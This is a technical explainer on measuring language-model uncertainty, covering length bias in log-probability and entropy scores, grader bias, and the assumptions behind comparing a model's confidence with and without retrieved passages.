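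Suppose the fitted line for the mean negative log-probability is *û* = 0.30 − 0.008|*y*| (the coefficients are invented). The wrong 20-token answer above has a score of 0.16 and a predicted score of 0.14, so its corrected uncertainty is 0.02. The correct one-token answer has a score of 0.22 and a predicted score of 0.29, so its corrected uncertainty is −0.07. The correct answer now ranks as more certain than the wrong one.

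If quality changes with length, this procedure removes useful information. For summarisation and arithmetic, Vashurin and colleagues therefore use a labelled set to fit a second line, *q̂* = *δ*|*y*| + *γ*, that predicts quality from length. The corrected score is *u* − *û* − *q̂*, which assigns lower uncertainty to lengths with higher expected quality. Subtracting *q̂* from an uncertainty score makes sense only if uncertainty and quality are on comparable scales.

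Their measure of success is the prediction–rejection ratio, which tracks how quickly average quality improves as outputs are discarded, starting with the most uncertain. Discarding outputs in random order scores 0, and discarding them from worst to best scores 1. The table shows the average gain from the correction, with translation quality measured by COMET, an automatic scorer.

| Uncertainty score | Translation | Summarisation | Arithmetic |
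|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability, total | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Negative log-probability, mean | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Length-normalised entropy, sampled | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

For Llama on arithmetic, the score for mean log-probability rose from 0.30 to 0.38. The score for total log-probability did not improve, presumably because the total was already biased against long solutions, which were less accurate. Length-normalised entropy improved little in any setting because it had less bias to remove.

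RAG was not among the tasks, and the correction can hide the effect of retrieval when a run with passages is compared to a run without them. Suppose passages lower uncertainty from 0.40 to 0.20 at every length. If a user fits a separate line to each run, the corrected scores of both runs average zero, and the difference between them is lost. Fitting one line to both runs avoids this, but if passages also change the length of answers, the slope will include part of the effect of retrieval. A reasonable compromise is to fit one shared slope with a separate intercept for each run, and to subtract only the slope times the length.

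A straight line may not suit very short answers. In the simple model, the mean falls as 1/*L*, steeply between one token and five and very little beyond twenty. Vashurin and colleagues found that a cubic did about as well as a straight line for mean token entropy, but they deliberately chose tasks with long outputs. For answers of a few words, a user should plot the scores against length before trusting a line.

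### Graders that also depend on length

Testing any of these scores requires a grader that marks each answer right or wrong, and many automatic graders also have a length bias. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that AUROC becomes misleading when the score and the grader share this bias.

Random grading errors do less damage. Let *p* be the share of answers marked right that are right, and *r* the share of those marked wrong that are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, the formula of Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

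measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5)(*p* + *r* − 1)

When *p* and *r* are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Both are underestimates, but the better score still ranks first.

Grading errors that depend on answer length can change the ranking. ROUGE-L, a common grader, finds the longest series of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference. Its F1 version combines recall, the share of the reference that the answer covers, with precision, the share of the answer that matches the reference. If the reference is "Old Trafford", the answer "Manchester United play their home games at Old Trafford" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/9, so its F1 is 0.36. A grader with a cut-off of 0.5 marks this true answer wrong. With a cut-off of 0.3, any answer of 12 words or more fails against a two-word reference.

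Like the grader, the total log-probability penalises long answers, so its AUROC rises when the grader wrongly fails long answers that are correct. In an extreme case, if every answer is correct and the grader fails all the long ones, answer length alone has an AUROC of 1 even though there are no mistakes to detect. The mean log-probability often favours long answers, which lowers its AUROC for the same reason. Such a grader therefore can't fairly settle whether to divide by length. Kuhn and colleagues graded with ROUGE-L and a cut-off of 0.3, so their finding about normalisation on CoQA may partly reflect the grader. They report that their method held up with exact matching and ROUGE-1, but these also depend on the wording of the answer.

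Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by applying 8 uncertainty methods to 4 models of about 7 billion parameters on 4 question-answering datasets. They changed only the grader, using 7 in all, and the ranking of the methods changed with it. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive under graders based on shared words or on embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but came last under graders that use a language model as judge.

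To test which graders were reliable, people labelled 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, with four labels per answer. The two graders that agreed best with the human labels were Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model prompted to act as judge, and AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. ROUGE-L recall came next, when an answer counted as correct only if it contained every word of the reference in order. Recall ignores the length of the answer, but a model can score well on it by naming several candidates, such as "Old Trafford or Wembley".

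Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as judge and checking it against human labels on each new task. They also warn against using the same model as judge and as part of the uncertainty method, because its errors could then correlate with the uncertainty scores. The check against human labels is particularly necessary for RAG, because they left SQuAD, their only dataset with a passage in the prompt, out of the human labelling to keep the annotators' task short.

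A biased grader can also distort a comparison of two runs. If retrieved passages make answers longer, ROUGE-L F1 will mark more correct answers as wrong in the retrieval run than in the no-retrieval run. Retrieval will then appear harmful where it changed only the wording, and this error will affect the evaluation of any uncertainty score tested against those labels.

### Alternatives to a plain mean

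Averaging causes dilution, so one alternative is to score an answer by its least certain token, and another is to score only the tokens that state the fact. The table compares them on two invented pairs of answers. Pair 1 is the dilution example. In pair 2, the correct answer has 20 tokens, and its first word has a log-probability of −1.61 only because the sentence could have begun in many ways. The other 19 tokens, including the name, each have a log-probability of −0.05. The wrong answer is one token with a probability of 0.5.

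| Score | Pair 1: wrong, long | Pair 1: right, short | Pair 2: right, long | Pair 2: wrong, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −3.25 | −0.22 | −2.56 | −0.69 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.13 | −0.69 |
| Lowest token log-probability | −2.30 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 |
| Log-probability of the name | −2.30 | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.69 |

Choosing by total log-probability or by the lowest token log-probability gives the right answer in pair 1 and the wrong one in pair 2. Choosing by the mean gives the wrong answer in pair 1 and the right one in pair 2. Only the log-probability of the name gives the right answer in both pairs.

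Scoring an answer by its least certain token, or by its maximum token entropy, also creates a length bias, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an uncertain word. If each token independently has a 5% chance of falling where several wordings would fit, a 20-token answer has a 64% chance of containing at least one such token. Like the total, the maximum therefore tends to make long answers look uncertain.

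Scoring only the name works well in the table, but real results are weaker. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) introduced HalluEntity, a dataset of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 "entities". An entity here is any meaningful unit of text, including phrases such as "strategic thinking" as well as names and dates. About 15% of the entities were false. Other models assigned probabilities to the text, and the researchers averaged the token scores within each entity. The results below are for Llama 3 8B.

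| Score for each entity | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Precision here is the share of flagged entities that were false, and recall is the share of false entities that were flagged, both measured at the cut-off that best balances the two. Plain log-probability had a precision of 18%, barely above the 15% expected from random flagging. Yeh and colleagues found that some scores often assign high uncertainty to informative words such as names, even when those words are correct.

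The two better methods use more context. SAR weights each token by how much removing it changes the sentence's meaning. Focus scores only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and carries over uncertainty from the earlier words the model attended to. Focus did best by a clear margin, but it needs the model's attention weights, which limits it to open models.

The test may understate how much a model's probabilities can show about its own answers, because the probabilities came from models that hadn't written the biographies. Short factual answers are also easier to score, since there is usually only one name to score. A user still has to find that name in both answers and leave out names repeated from the question, such as "Manchester United", which are easy to predict and would dilute the score again.

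It is also possible to keep the mean and add the maximum. This is the idea behind the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), which Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compute from the token entropies of a single answer. They first pool the token entropies from a reference set of answers. Let *G*(*z*) be the share of those entropies that are no higher than *z*. The score is then

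CES = √(*G*(mean entropy) × *G*(maximum entropy))

Suppose two answers have the same mean entropy, higher than that of 70% of the reference tokens. If the highest token entropy in the first answer exceeds that of 98% of the reference tokens, and the highest in the second exceeds that of 75%, the answers score 0.83 and 0.72. The first scores higher because it contains a single doubtful token that the mean alone would hide.

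Villani and colleagues tested CES on ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each model-dataset pair. Its median AUROC was about 0.65, and its typical advantage over length-normalised entropy and perplexity was only 0.007. Those two measures have identical AUROCs in the detailed results, so they are probably the same quantity on different scales. A reference set without labels worked as well as one that contained only correct answers, so CES can be set up without labelling any answers.

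An advantage this small may not carry over to new data. The researchers measured AUROC on the same answers that supplied the reference entropies. They also compared 44 ways of combining the mean, maximum and other summaries on the same experiments, and this formula ranked first. On CoQA, where the prompt includes a passage, CES scored 0.004 to 0.012 lower than length-normalised entropy for all three GPT-4.1 models. Villani and colleagues add that CES loses power on answers of fewer than 10 tokens, which include many of the short factual answers people use RAG to get.

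## Setting up the comparison with and without retrieval

Comparing a model's confidence with and without retrieval can mislead if the runs differ in anything besides the content of the passages, or if the scores cover text that isn't comparable.

### The procedure

1. Fix the model, the instructions and the decoding. Both runs need the same model version, temperature, length limit and chat format, with greedy decoding unless the score needs samples. The instructions should differ only where they must, and both should ask for the same form of answer, such as the name alone.
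2. Run both prompts and save every token with its log-probability. Save the passages too, because a later search may return different ones.
3. Align the outputs. Either give both runs the same opening words (a shared prefix) and compare their next tokens, or compare the whole answers.
4. Compute the score *s* for each run and take the difference, *D* = *s*(with passages) − *s*(without passages). A higher score must mean more confidence, so entropies need a minus sign.
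5. If *D* is above zero, use the output of the retrieval run. If it is below zero, use the other.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) applies this rule to whole answers, using mean token probability as the score. The questions are paired with correct and deliberately altered documents.

### Two ways to align the outputs

Suppose the model answers "Old Trafford" without passages and "Wembley Stadium in London" when given the report of the cup final. The stadium probabilities in this section are invented.

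| Position | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old, 0.70 | Wembley, 0.60 |
| 2 | Trafford, 0.98 | Stadium, 0.90 |
| 3 | (ended) | in, 0.98 |
| 4 | (ended) | London, 0.98 |

At position 1, the two runs differ only in the passages. At position 2, one run is continuing "Old" and the other "Wembley". "Trafford" gets a higher probability than the other run's second token because little else can follow "Old" here, whereas "Wembley" could be a complete answer. This difference in probability doesn't show whether the passages helped. The same problem affects every later position once the runs choose different tokens.

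With a shared prefix, both runs predict the next token after the same words, whichever run would have written them.

| Shared prefix | Top token without passages | Top token with passages | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Old, 0.70 (−0.36) | Wembley, 0.60 (−0.51) | −0.15 |
| Old | Trafford, 0.98 (−0.02) | Trafford, 0.97 (−0.03) | −0.01 |

The first difference is negative, so the rule selects "Old" and adds it to the text of both runs. Both then predict "Trafford", so the choice between them no longer matters. This design identifies the token where the two runs' predictions differ. It requires an interface that lets the user supply the start of the answer, and new calls to the model wherever the prefix differs from what a run generated.

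Comparing whole answers avoids that work, but brings back the question of length.

| Run | Answer | Total log-probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without passages | Old Trafford | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| With passages | Wembley Stadium in London | −0.66 | −0.16 |

The total log-probability is higher for Old Trafford, but the mean is higher for Wembley because "in" and "London" are easy to predict. If both prompts had asked for only the name and the second run had answered "Wembley", its mean would have been −0.51 and the right answer would have scored higher on both measures.

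### Whose words go in the prefix

A shared prefix allows a fair comparison only if it is equally natural to both runs, and in live use one of the runs will often have written it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained to act as assistants have lower entropy when continuing their own text than another model's. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models of about 2 billion.

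One of their experiments comes close to the shared-prefix design. They took the opening words of a model's reply to a specific prompt, such as a request to describe haggis, and placed them after a vaguer prompt that asked the model to think of a food. In all eight subject areas they tried, the assistant model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the vaguer prompt than after the original one. The base model, trained only to predict text, showed the reverse.

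They also traced part of the mechanism. When they appended a single token to a fixed context, the entropy at the next position rose more (or fell less) the more surprising the token was to the model. In the stadium example, "Wembley" had a probability of only 0.20 in the no-retrieval run. Using it as a prefix would probably be enough to raise that run's entropy, which would make the retrieval run look better by comparison.

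G. and Lindsey didn't test retrieval, so the size of this bias in RAG is unknown, but a gap of 0.1 nats would still reverse many close comparisons. One check is to repeat the comparison with the other run's words as the prefix and see whether the result changes. In a test with known answers, the prefix can come from reference text, as in the token-level test by Xu and colleagues. This is fairer because neither run generated that text, although a retrieved passage with the same wording still makes the text more probable in the retrieval run.

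### Better predictions of reference text

Reference text has a drawback of its own: a system can predict it better without writing better text. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) showed this with an older form of retrieval that puts no passages in the prompt. A kNN-LM searches a collection for places where the preceding words resemble the current text, and builds a distribution from the words that came next in those places. It then mixes this with the model's own distribution:

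*p*(mixed) = 0.25 *p*(retrieved) + 0.75 *p*(model)

The model was GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, and the text came from Wikipedia. Retrieval lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, an average gain of 0.16 in log-probability per token, but it made 58% of the reference tokens less probable.

Under this formula, the mixed probability is at least 0.75 times the model's own, so no token can lose more than 0.29 in log-probability. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.001 can gain as much as 5.5. A minority of large gains can therefore outweigh many small losses in the average.

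Retrieval lowered perplexity, but a human evaluation showed no matching improvement in the generated text. Three professional teachers or editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the version without retrieval 51% of the time. All three agreed on only 17 pairs, so the test could have missed a small difference. The retrieved distribution also became uncertain faster than the model's own as the generated text grew longer. The paper suggests that this happened because the search then relied on the model's own words, which drift away from anything in the collection.

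Passages in a prompt change the distribution differently, and the 0.29 limit on losses does not apply, but judging by an average is still a problem. Anyone who tests on reference text should also count the share of tokens that improved and have someone grade the answers each run generates.

### Assumption 1: equal confidence means equal accuracy

The rule of choosing the more confident run depends on four assumptions, and if any one fails, the choice can be reversed. The most basic assumption is that a given level of confidence means the same thing in both runs.

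Let *c*₀ be the confidence of the no-retrieval run on some question and *c*_R that of the retrieval run. Let *a*₀(*c*) be the share of answers that are correct when the no-retrieval run has confidence *c*, and *a*_R(*c*) the same share for the retrieval run. If these curves are all the user has to go on, the better choice is retrieval whenever

*a*_R(*c*_R) > *a*₀(*c*₀)

The rule instead selects retrieval whenever *c*_R > *c*₀. If both runs have the same curve and it rises with confidence, the two conditions are identical, so the sign of the difference is reliable.

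If the curves differ, the retrieval run may be less accurate than the no-retrieval run at some confidence *c*. When *c*₀ equals *c* and *c*_R is very slightly higher, the rule picks retrieval, but if the curves are smooth, the no-retrieval answer is still more likely to be right. The rule also fails if the runs share a curve that falls anywhere, because the more confident answer can then be the less accurate one. The sign is therefore reliable for every pair of scores only if both runs have the same increasing relation between confidence and accuracy.

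Suppose that without retrieval, answers with a confidence of 0.6 are correct 65% of the time, and that with retrieval, answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 55% of the time. The log-probability is 0.41 higher with retrieval, but choosing the retrieval answer on that basis lowers the chance of being correct by ten percentage points. If accuracy rises one for one with confidence in each run, the retrieval answer is more likely to be correct only when its confidence is more than 0.40 higher. That is impossible when the no-retrieval answer has a confidence of 0.6 or above, because confidence cannot exceed 1.

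Neither run has to be calibrated for the rule to work. If accuracy were 20 points below confidence in both runs, the rule would still put them in the right order.

An accuracy of 55% at a confidence of 0.9 can result from the mix of accurate and misleading passages. Suppose that, at this confidence, 98% of answers are correct when the passage is accurate and 12% when it is misleading. If nine in ten passages are accurate, 89% of answers are correct overall, which looks like good calibration. If only half are accurate, the figure is 55%. The calibration curve for the retrieval run therefore depends on both the model and the collection, and must be measured again if the collection changes.

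The calibration curve must also hold on the questions where the two runs give different answers, because the rule matters only there. Suppose the retrieval run gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9, and 90 are correct. If the two runs agree on 80 of these questions and 78 of those answers are correct, then only 12 of the other 20 are. The retrieval run is calibrated across all 100 questions, but it is right on only 60% of those where the user must choose between two answers.

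Wu and colleagues found that answer probabilities were spread almost evenly without a document and heavily skewed with one. The skew alone doesn't contradict the assumption, because good passages should raise confidence.

### How post-training changes calibration

Most models that people use have gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant and can damage its calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. Post-trained models were often poorly calibrated and usually overconfident.

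Their explanation starts from the training objective. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where it is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would reduce its loss, which training minimises, so training should remove the error if the correction is easy to learn. This argument doesn't apply to post-training by reward or preference, which has a different objective. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds that when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a confident wrong guess gets the same reward as declining to answer.

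Three versions of Mistral-7B give a cleaner comparison. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. This fits the explanation, because pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers use the ordinary prediction loss and DPO does not.

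Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare a model's entropy on text it generates with its loss, or average negative log-probability, on human text. The two should match if the model is as uncertain as its errors warrant. Instruction tuning made the models more confident, lowering their entropy, but raised their loss on human text. The largest ended with too little entropy to match the loss.

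Overconfidence doesn't distort the comparison if it affects both runs equally. None of these studies compared runs with and without retrieved passages, so they don't show whether the effect is equal. They do give a reason not to apply a confidence curve measured on a base model to the assistant built from it.

### Assumption 2: uncertainty reflects missing knowledge

A model can also be uncertain because it could word the same answer in several ways. Suppose that without passages it is sure which ground to name but unsure how to begin its answer, and that the cup final report then makes it unsure which ground is correct.

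| First token | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Old (Trafford) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The (Theatre of Dreams) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Manchester (United play at Old Trafford) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Wembley | 0 | 0.60 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.03 | 0.67 |

The retrieval run has the higher top probability and the lower entropy, so both scores select Wembley. Adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning selects Old Trafford instead, because the no-retrieval run gives it a probability of 1, while the retrieval run gives Wembley 0.60. Retrieved passages may cause this fairly often, because the model can copy a phrase from them, which can make its wording more certain whether or not the phrase answers the question.

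The form of the text also affects the scores. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured token confidence in five reasoning models. Punctuation, formatting, mathematical symbols and digits had higher confidence on average than ordinary words. When a word was split into several tokens, the later pieces had higher confidence than the first, probably because the first piece largely determines the rest. An answer laid out as a list, or full of long names, can therefore receive a higher confidence score than a plain sentence with the same content. Leaving out the later pieces of words did not consistently improve the scores.

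Grouping sampled answers by meaning deals more directly with differences in wording. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated by this measure whether they answered in a word or a full sentence. But grouping can't help when a question has several right answers, such as a request to name any ground where United have won a trophy. Without retrieval, the model may divide its probability among many true answers, while retrieved passages may steer it to one.

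### Assumption 3: passages change confidence only through their content

Adding passages also makes the prompt longer, changes its layout and usually means including an instruction to use them. When we compare confidence with and without retrieval, we attribute the whole change to what the passages state, including any effect these other changes have.

Suppose the model answers Old Trafford with probability 0.55 without passages, and Wembley with probability 0.65 when given the cup final report. The rule selects Wembley. Now suppose an unrelated passage of the same length, about the city's tram network, leaves the answer at Old Trafford but raises its probability to 0.70. That increase of 0.15 comes from the mere presence of a passage. With this fairer baseline, the rule selects Old Trafford, because 0.70 is higher than the report's 0.65.

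There is some evidence that a prompt's format and wording affect a model's entropy and answers. When G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the same responses in different formats, its entropy was lowest when the text was in the assistant's turn. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing questions accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers from Llama 2's chat version than from its base version. In *ClashEval*, how often GPT-4 adopted the document's answer changed when it was told to use reasonable judgement instead of strictly obeying the document.

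Token position also complicates the comparison. Cao and colleagues found that the entropy per token of base models rises as they generate more text, because small errors accumulate and take the model further from its training text. If retrieved passages lead to a longer answer, its later tokens are at positions that don't exist in the answer without retrieval.

Comparing runs with and without retrieval does not isolate how much the mere presence of a passage shifts the model's confidence. A user can measure this by adding a third run with unrelated passages of similar length and format. This control is imperfect because irrelevant text can distract the model or prompt it to refuse, but a large shift between the control and the no-retrieval run suggests that *D* reflects more than the content of the retrieved passages.

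### Assumption 4: the scored tokens carry the uncertainty

Reasoning models write out long working before a short answer. By the time they reach the answer, the working has often settled it, and the final tokens do little more than copy the conclusion. The probability of an answer is really an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

*P*(answer) = Σ *P*(reasoning) × *P*(answer | reasoning)

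The log-probabilities of the answer tokens give only the last factor, the probability of the answer given one chain of reasoning. Suppose that without passages, 80 of 100 sampled chains end with the answer Old Trafford, each with an answer probability of 0.97. With the cup final report, 55 of 100 end with Wembley, each with an answer probability of 0.99. Comparing the answer tokens from one typical chain per run favours Wembley, 0.99 to 0.97, but comparing the shares of chains favours Old Trafford, 0.80 to 0.55.

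In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) prompted two models to answer multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, either immediately or after step-by-step reasoning. They then computed the entropy over the answer options.

| Model | Accuracy, direct → reasoned | Fall in entropy | AUROC, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
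| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.5% → 97.7% | 72% | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.4% → 87.9% | 93% | 0.78 → 0.70 |

Reasoning made both models more accurate and much more confident, but it made their confidence a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Some of the drop in AUROC may be because the remaining errors are harder to detect. After reasoning, the DeepSeek model had lower entropy than Llama even though it made about five times as many errors.

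Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer does not solve the problem. A comparison with and without retrieval has to rank two answers to the same question, but most published AUROC figures pool answers to different questions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right and all ten score 1, while only one answer to the second is right and all ten score 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question the score ranks answers no better than chance.

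They then measured how well the scores ranked answers to the same question, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Averaged over the whole response, entropy had an AUROC of 0.532 and the log-probability of the top token 0.528. Their best score, the gap between the logits of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, reached 0.615 over the whole response and 0.633 over the answer tokens alone. Evidence of correctness was concentrated near the end, while the opening tokens mostly indicated how hard the question was. They used only one prompt per question, and changing the prompt might separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Still, AUROCs this close to 0.5 are a poor basis for choosing between two runs.

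Confidence scores over long reasoning can also measure its length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 chains of reasoning for each of 500 mathematics problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The score was the lowest average confidence over any window of 2,048 tokens. Its AUROC within problems was 0.585 on one set and 0.625 on the other, but ranking the chains from shortest to longest did better on the first (0.715) and about as well on the second (0.636). With the effect of length removed, the score's AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520. Like the lowest token log-probability of an answer, this score tends to fall as the text gets longer, so if retrieved passages simply give a model more to discuss, the retrieval run is likely to score worse regardless of its conclusion.

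*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that, in mathematics and logic, the way uncertainty changes during reasoning strongly predicts whether the final answer is correct. To be useful for comparing answers with and without retrieval, this signal would have to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

Sampling several chains from each run and comparing how often each answer appears comes closest to the formula for *P*(answer). Cheng and colleagues found that methods based on agreement between samples held up better when models reasoned than methods based on the model's probabilities. The frequencies still need checking against known answers. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school arithmetic, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples, so the models were underconfident.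 Post-trained models were also underconfident on this arithmetic, but they were overconfident on harder mathematics.

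## How well the comparison works on single tokens

When retrieval changes the next token, choosing the more confident run picks the right one more reliably than chance, but often only slightly. In the main test, by Xu and colleagues, preferring the run with the higher top log-probability had an AUROC of 0.553 to 0.735, depending on the model and dataset, and preferring the run with the lower entropy had one of 0.560 to 0.740. The researchers used these rules as baselines for their own method, Tok-RAG, which scored 0.579 to 0.819. *Unveil the Duality of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) first reported the figures, under the method's earlier name, X-RAG.

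### How the test works

A position counts as a benefit if only the run with retrieval predicts the actual next token, and as a detriment if only the run without retrieval does. The researchers then add the actual next token to both runs, regardless of what either predicted. This practice, called teacher forcing, keeps the prefix correct throughout.

The comparison was tested on the second half of each text in four datasets: WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles), ASQA (questions with long answers), Bio (biographies) and Natural Questions (questions with short factual answers). The retrieved text came from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and the models were OPT-6.7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B.

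The paper's "length-normalised entropy" should just be token entropy when applied to a single token, since there is no length to divide by. But the appendix gives no formula, and the code might instead average the entropies of all the tokens up to that point. With a prefix of 49 tokens, the token in question would then contribute only a fiftieth of the score, and the rule would mostly measure how easily each run predicted the earlier text. Xu and colleagues link to a public code repository, and anyone reusing their entropy results should check the calculation there first.

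The AUROC figures are similarly ambiguous. AUROC measures how well a score, such as the difference in log-probability, ranks cases, but the paper describes only a yes-or-no rule. If the researchers computed AUROC from the yes-or-no decisions, it equals the average of the share of benefits where the rule chose retrieval and the share of detriments where it didn't. A rule that gets 80% of benefits and 60% of detriments right would score 0.70. If they used the size of the difference instead, the figures show how well the score ranks tokens, but not whether zero is a good cut-off.

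### Results for three models

| Model | Method | Generations | WikiText-103 | ASQA | Bio | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | Log-probability | 2 | 0.653 | 0.690 | 0.652 | 0.553 |
| | Entropy | 2 | 0.641 | 0.661 | 0.658 | 0.560 |
| | Word consistency | 10 | 0.640 | 0.694 | 0.654 | 0.551 |
| | Semantic consistency | 10 | 0.659 | 0.701 | 0.658 | 0.562 |
| | Tok-RAG | 2 | 0.686 | 0.723 | 0.663 | 0.579 |
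| Mistral-7B | Log-probability | 2 | 0.735 | 0.681 | 0.652 | 0.570 |
| | Entropy | 2 | 0.737 | 0.675 | 0.656 | 0.572 |
| | Word consistency | 10 | 0.722 | 0.692 | 0.648 | 0.570 |
| | Semantic consistency | 10 | 0.740 | 0.701 | 0.657 | 0.574 |
| | Tok-RAG | 2 | 0.759 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.585 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Log-probability | 2 | 0.735 | 0.685 | 0.621 | 0.674 |
| | Entropy | 2 | 0.740 | 0.687 | 0.637 | 0.680 |
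| | Word consistency | 10 | 0.735 | 0.701 | 0.625 | 0.682 |
| | Semantic consistency | 10 | 0.750 | 0.712 | 0.638 | 0.697 |
| | Tok-RAG | 2 | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.641 | 0.705 |

The two confidence rules are practically tied. Entropy scores higher in nine of the twelve comparisons, but both rules average an AUROC of 0.66 across all twelve. A user with access to only the top token's log-probability would therefore have done almost as well in this test.

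The consistency methods generate several answers and choose the run whose answers agree more. Word consistency counts the tokens that are identical in every answer, and on average it does no better than the confidence rules despite using ten generations. Semantic consistency compares the model's internal representations of the answers. It averages 0.67, about 0.01 higher than the confidence rules, but uses five times as many generations.

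Tok-RAG averages 0.69 and scores highest in every column, but its margin varies widely. It beats the next-best method by 0.07 for LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText-103, but by only 0.005, 0.007 and 0.003 for the three models on Bio.

Xu and colleagues mark all of Tok-RAG's results as significantly better than every baseline at the 5% level. In one of these results, Tok-RAG's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, is 52.90 against 52.88. A gap that small can pass a significance test if the sample is large enough, but it has no practical value. Tokens from the same text share a subject and a set of passages, so a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

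The results are weakest on Natural Questions, the dataset closest to how people usually use RAG. For OPT and Mistral, no method gets above 0.59. This may be partly because the test covers only the second half of each text. If the text is a two-token answer such as "Old Trafford", the test would skip "Old", the token that decides the answer, and cover only "Trafford", which is easy to predict once "Old" is in the prefix.

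The comparison may work less well in ordinary use than it did on WikiText-103. The text to be predicted and the retrieved passages both come from Wikipedia, so unless the researchers removed the source articles from the retrieval collection, the retriever could find the exact sentence the model had to continue. The model would then often be confident with retrieval because it was copying the right answer. A company's document collection will seldom contain the exact text of the answer.

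### What the labels leave out

An AUROC of 0.74 doesn't measure the share of correct tokens in the finished text, because the test covers only positions where the runs predict different tokens.

The paper doesn't make clear how it labels positions where the two runs predict different tokens and both are wrong. Under its definition, exactly one run must be right for a position to count as a benefit or a detriment. But in its description of the test set, a position is a benefit if only the retrieval run is right, and a detriment "otherwise". Taken literally, this would count "Wembley" against "Anfield" as a detriment, although the no-retrieval run was wrong too.

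This could change the test considerably. Suppose the runs differ at 1,000 positions: only the retrieval run is right at 300, only the other run is right at 200, and both are wrong at 500. Under the definition, the test has 500 positions, and 40% of them are detriments. Under the literal reading, it has all 1,000 and 70% are detriments, but retrieval did no harm at 500 of those 700. The test would then count a score as correct for favouring one wrong token over another.

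Even with the stricter labels, the test can't show whether a user could tell from a score that both runs are wrong. In live use, knowing this may matter more than choosing between the runs, because the user could then search again or decline to answer.

The labels also mark valid alternative wordings as wrong. These errors are probably most common where the model looks least certain, because positions with many valid wordings also have high entropy. If the errors were unrelated to confidence, they would only pull AUROC towards 0.5.

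One run can also score better because of its wording. Retrieved Wikipedia passages may lead the model to phrase a biography as Wikipedia does, so its tokens match a Wikipedia-style reference more often. The test would count this as a benefit of retrieval even when both runs had the facts right.

Finally, the test doesn't measure how the rules behave after a mistake, because the prefix is always correct. In live use, the prefix contains whatever the system has already written. If the system wrongly chose "Wembley" three words earlier, it now has to continue a false sentence.

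### Benefit and detriment as distances

Tok-RAG is based on a theory of how a model combines its own knowledge with retrieved text. The theory uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution, *Q*, predicts outcomes that follow another, *P*:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) ln(*P*(*v*)/*Q*(*v*))

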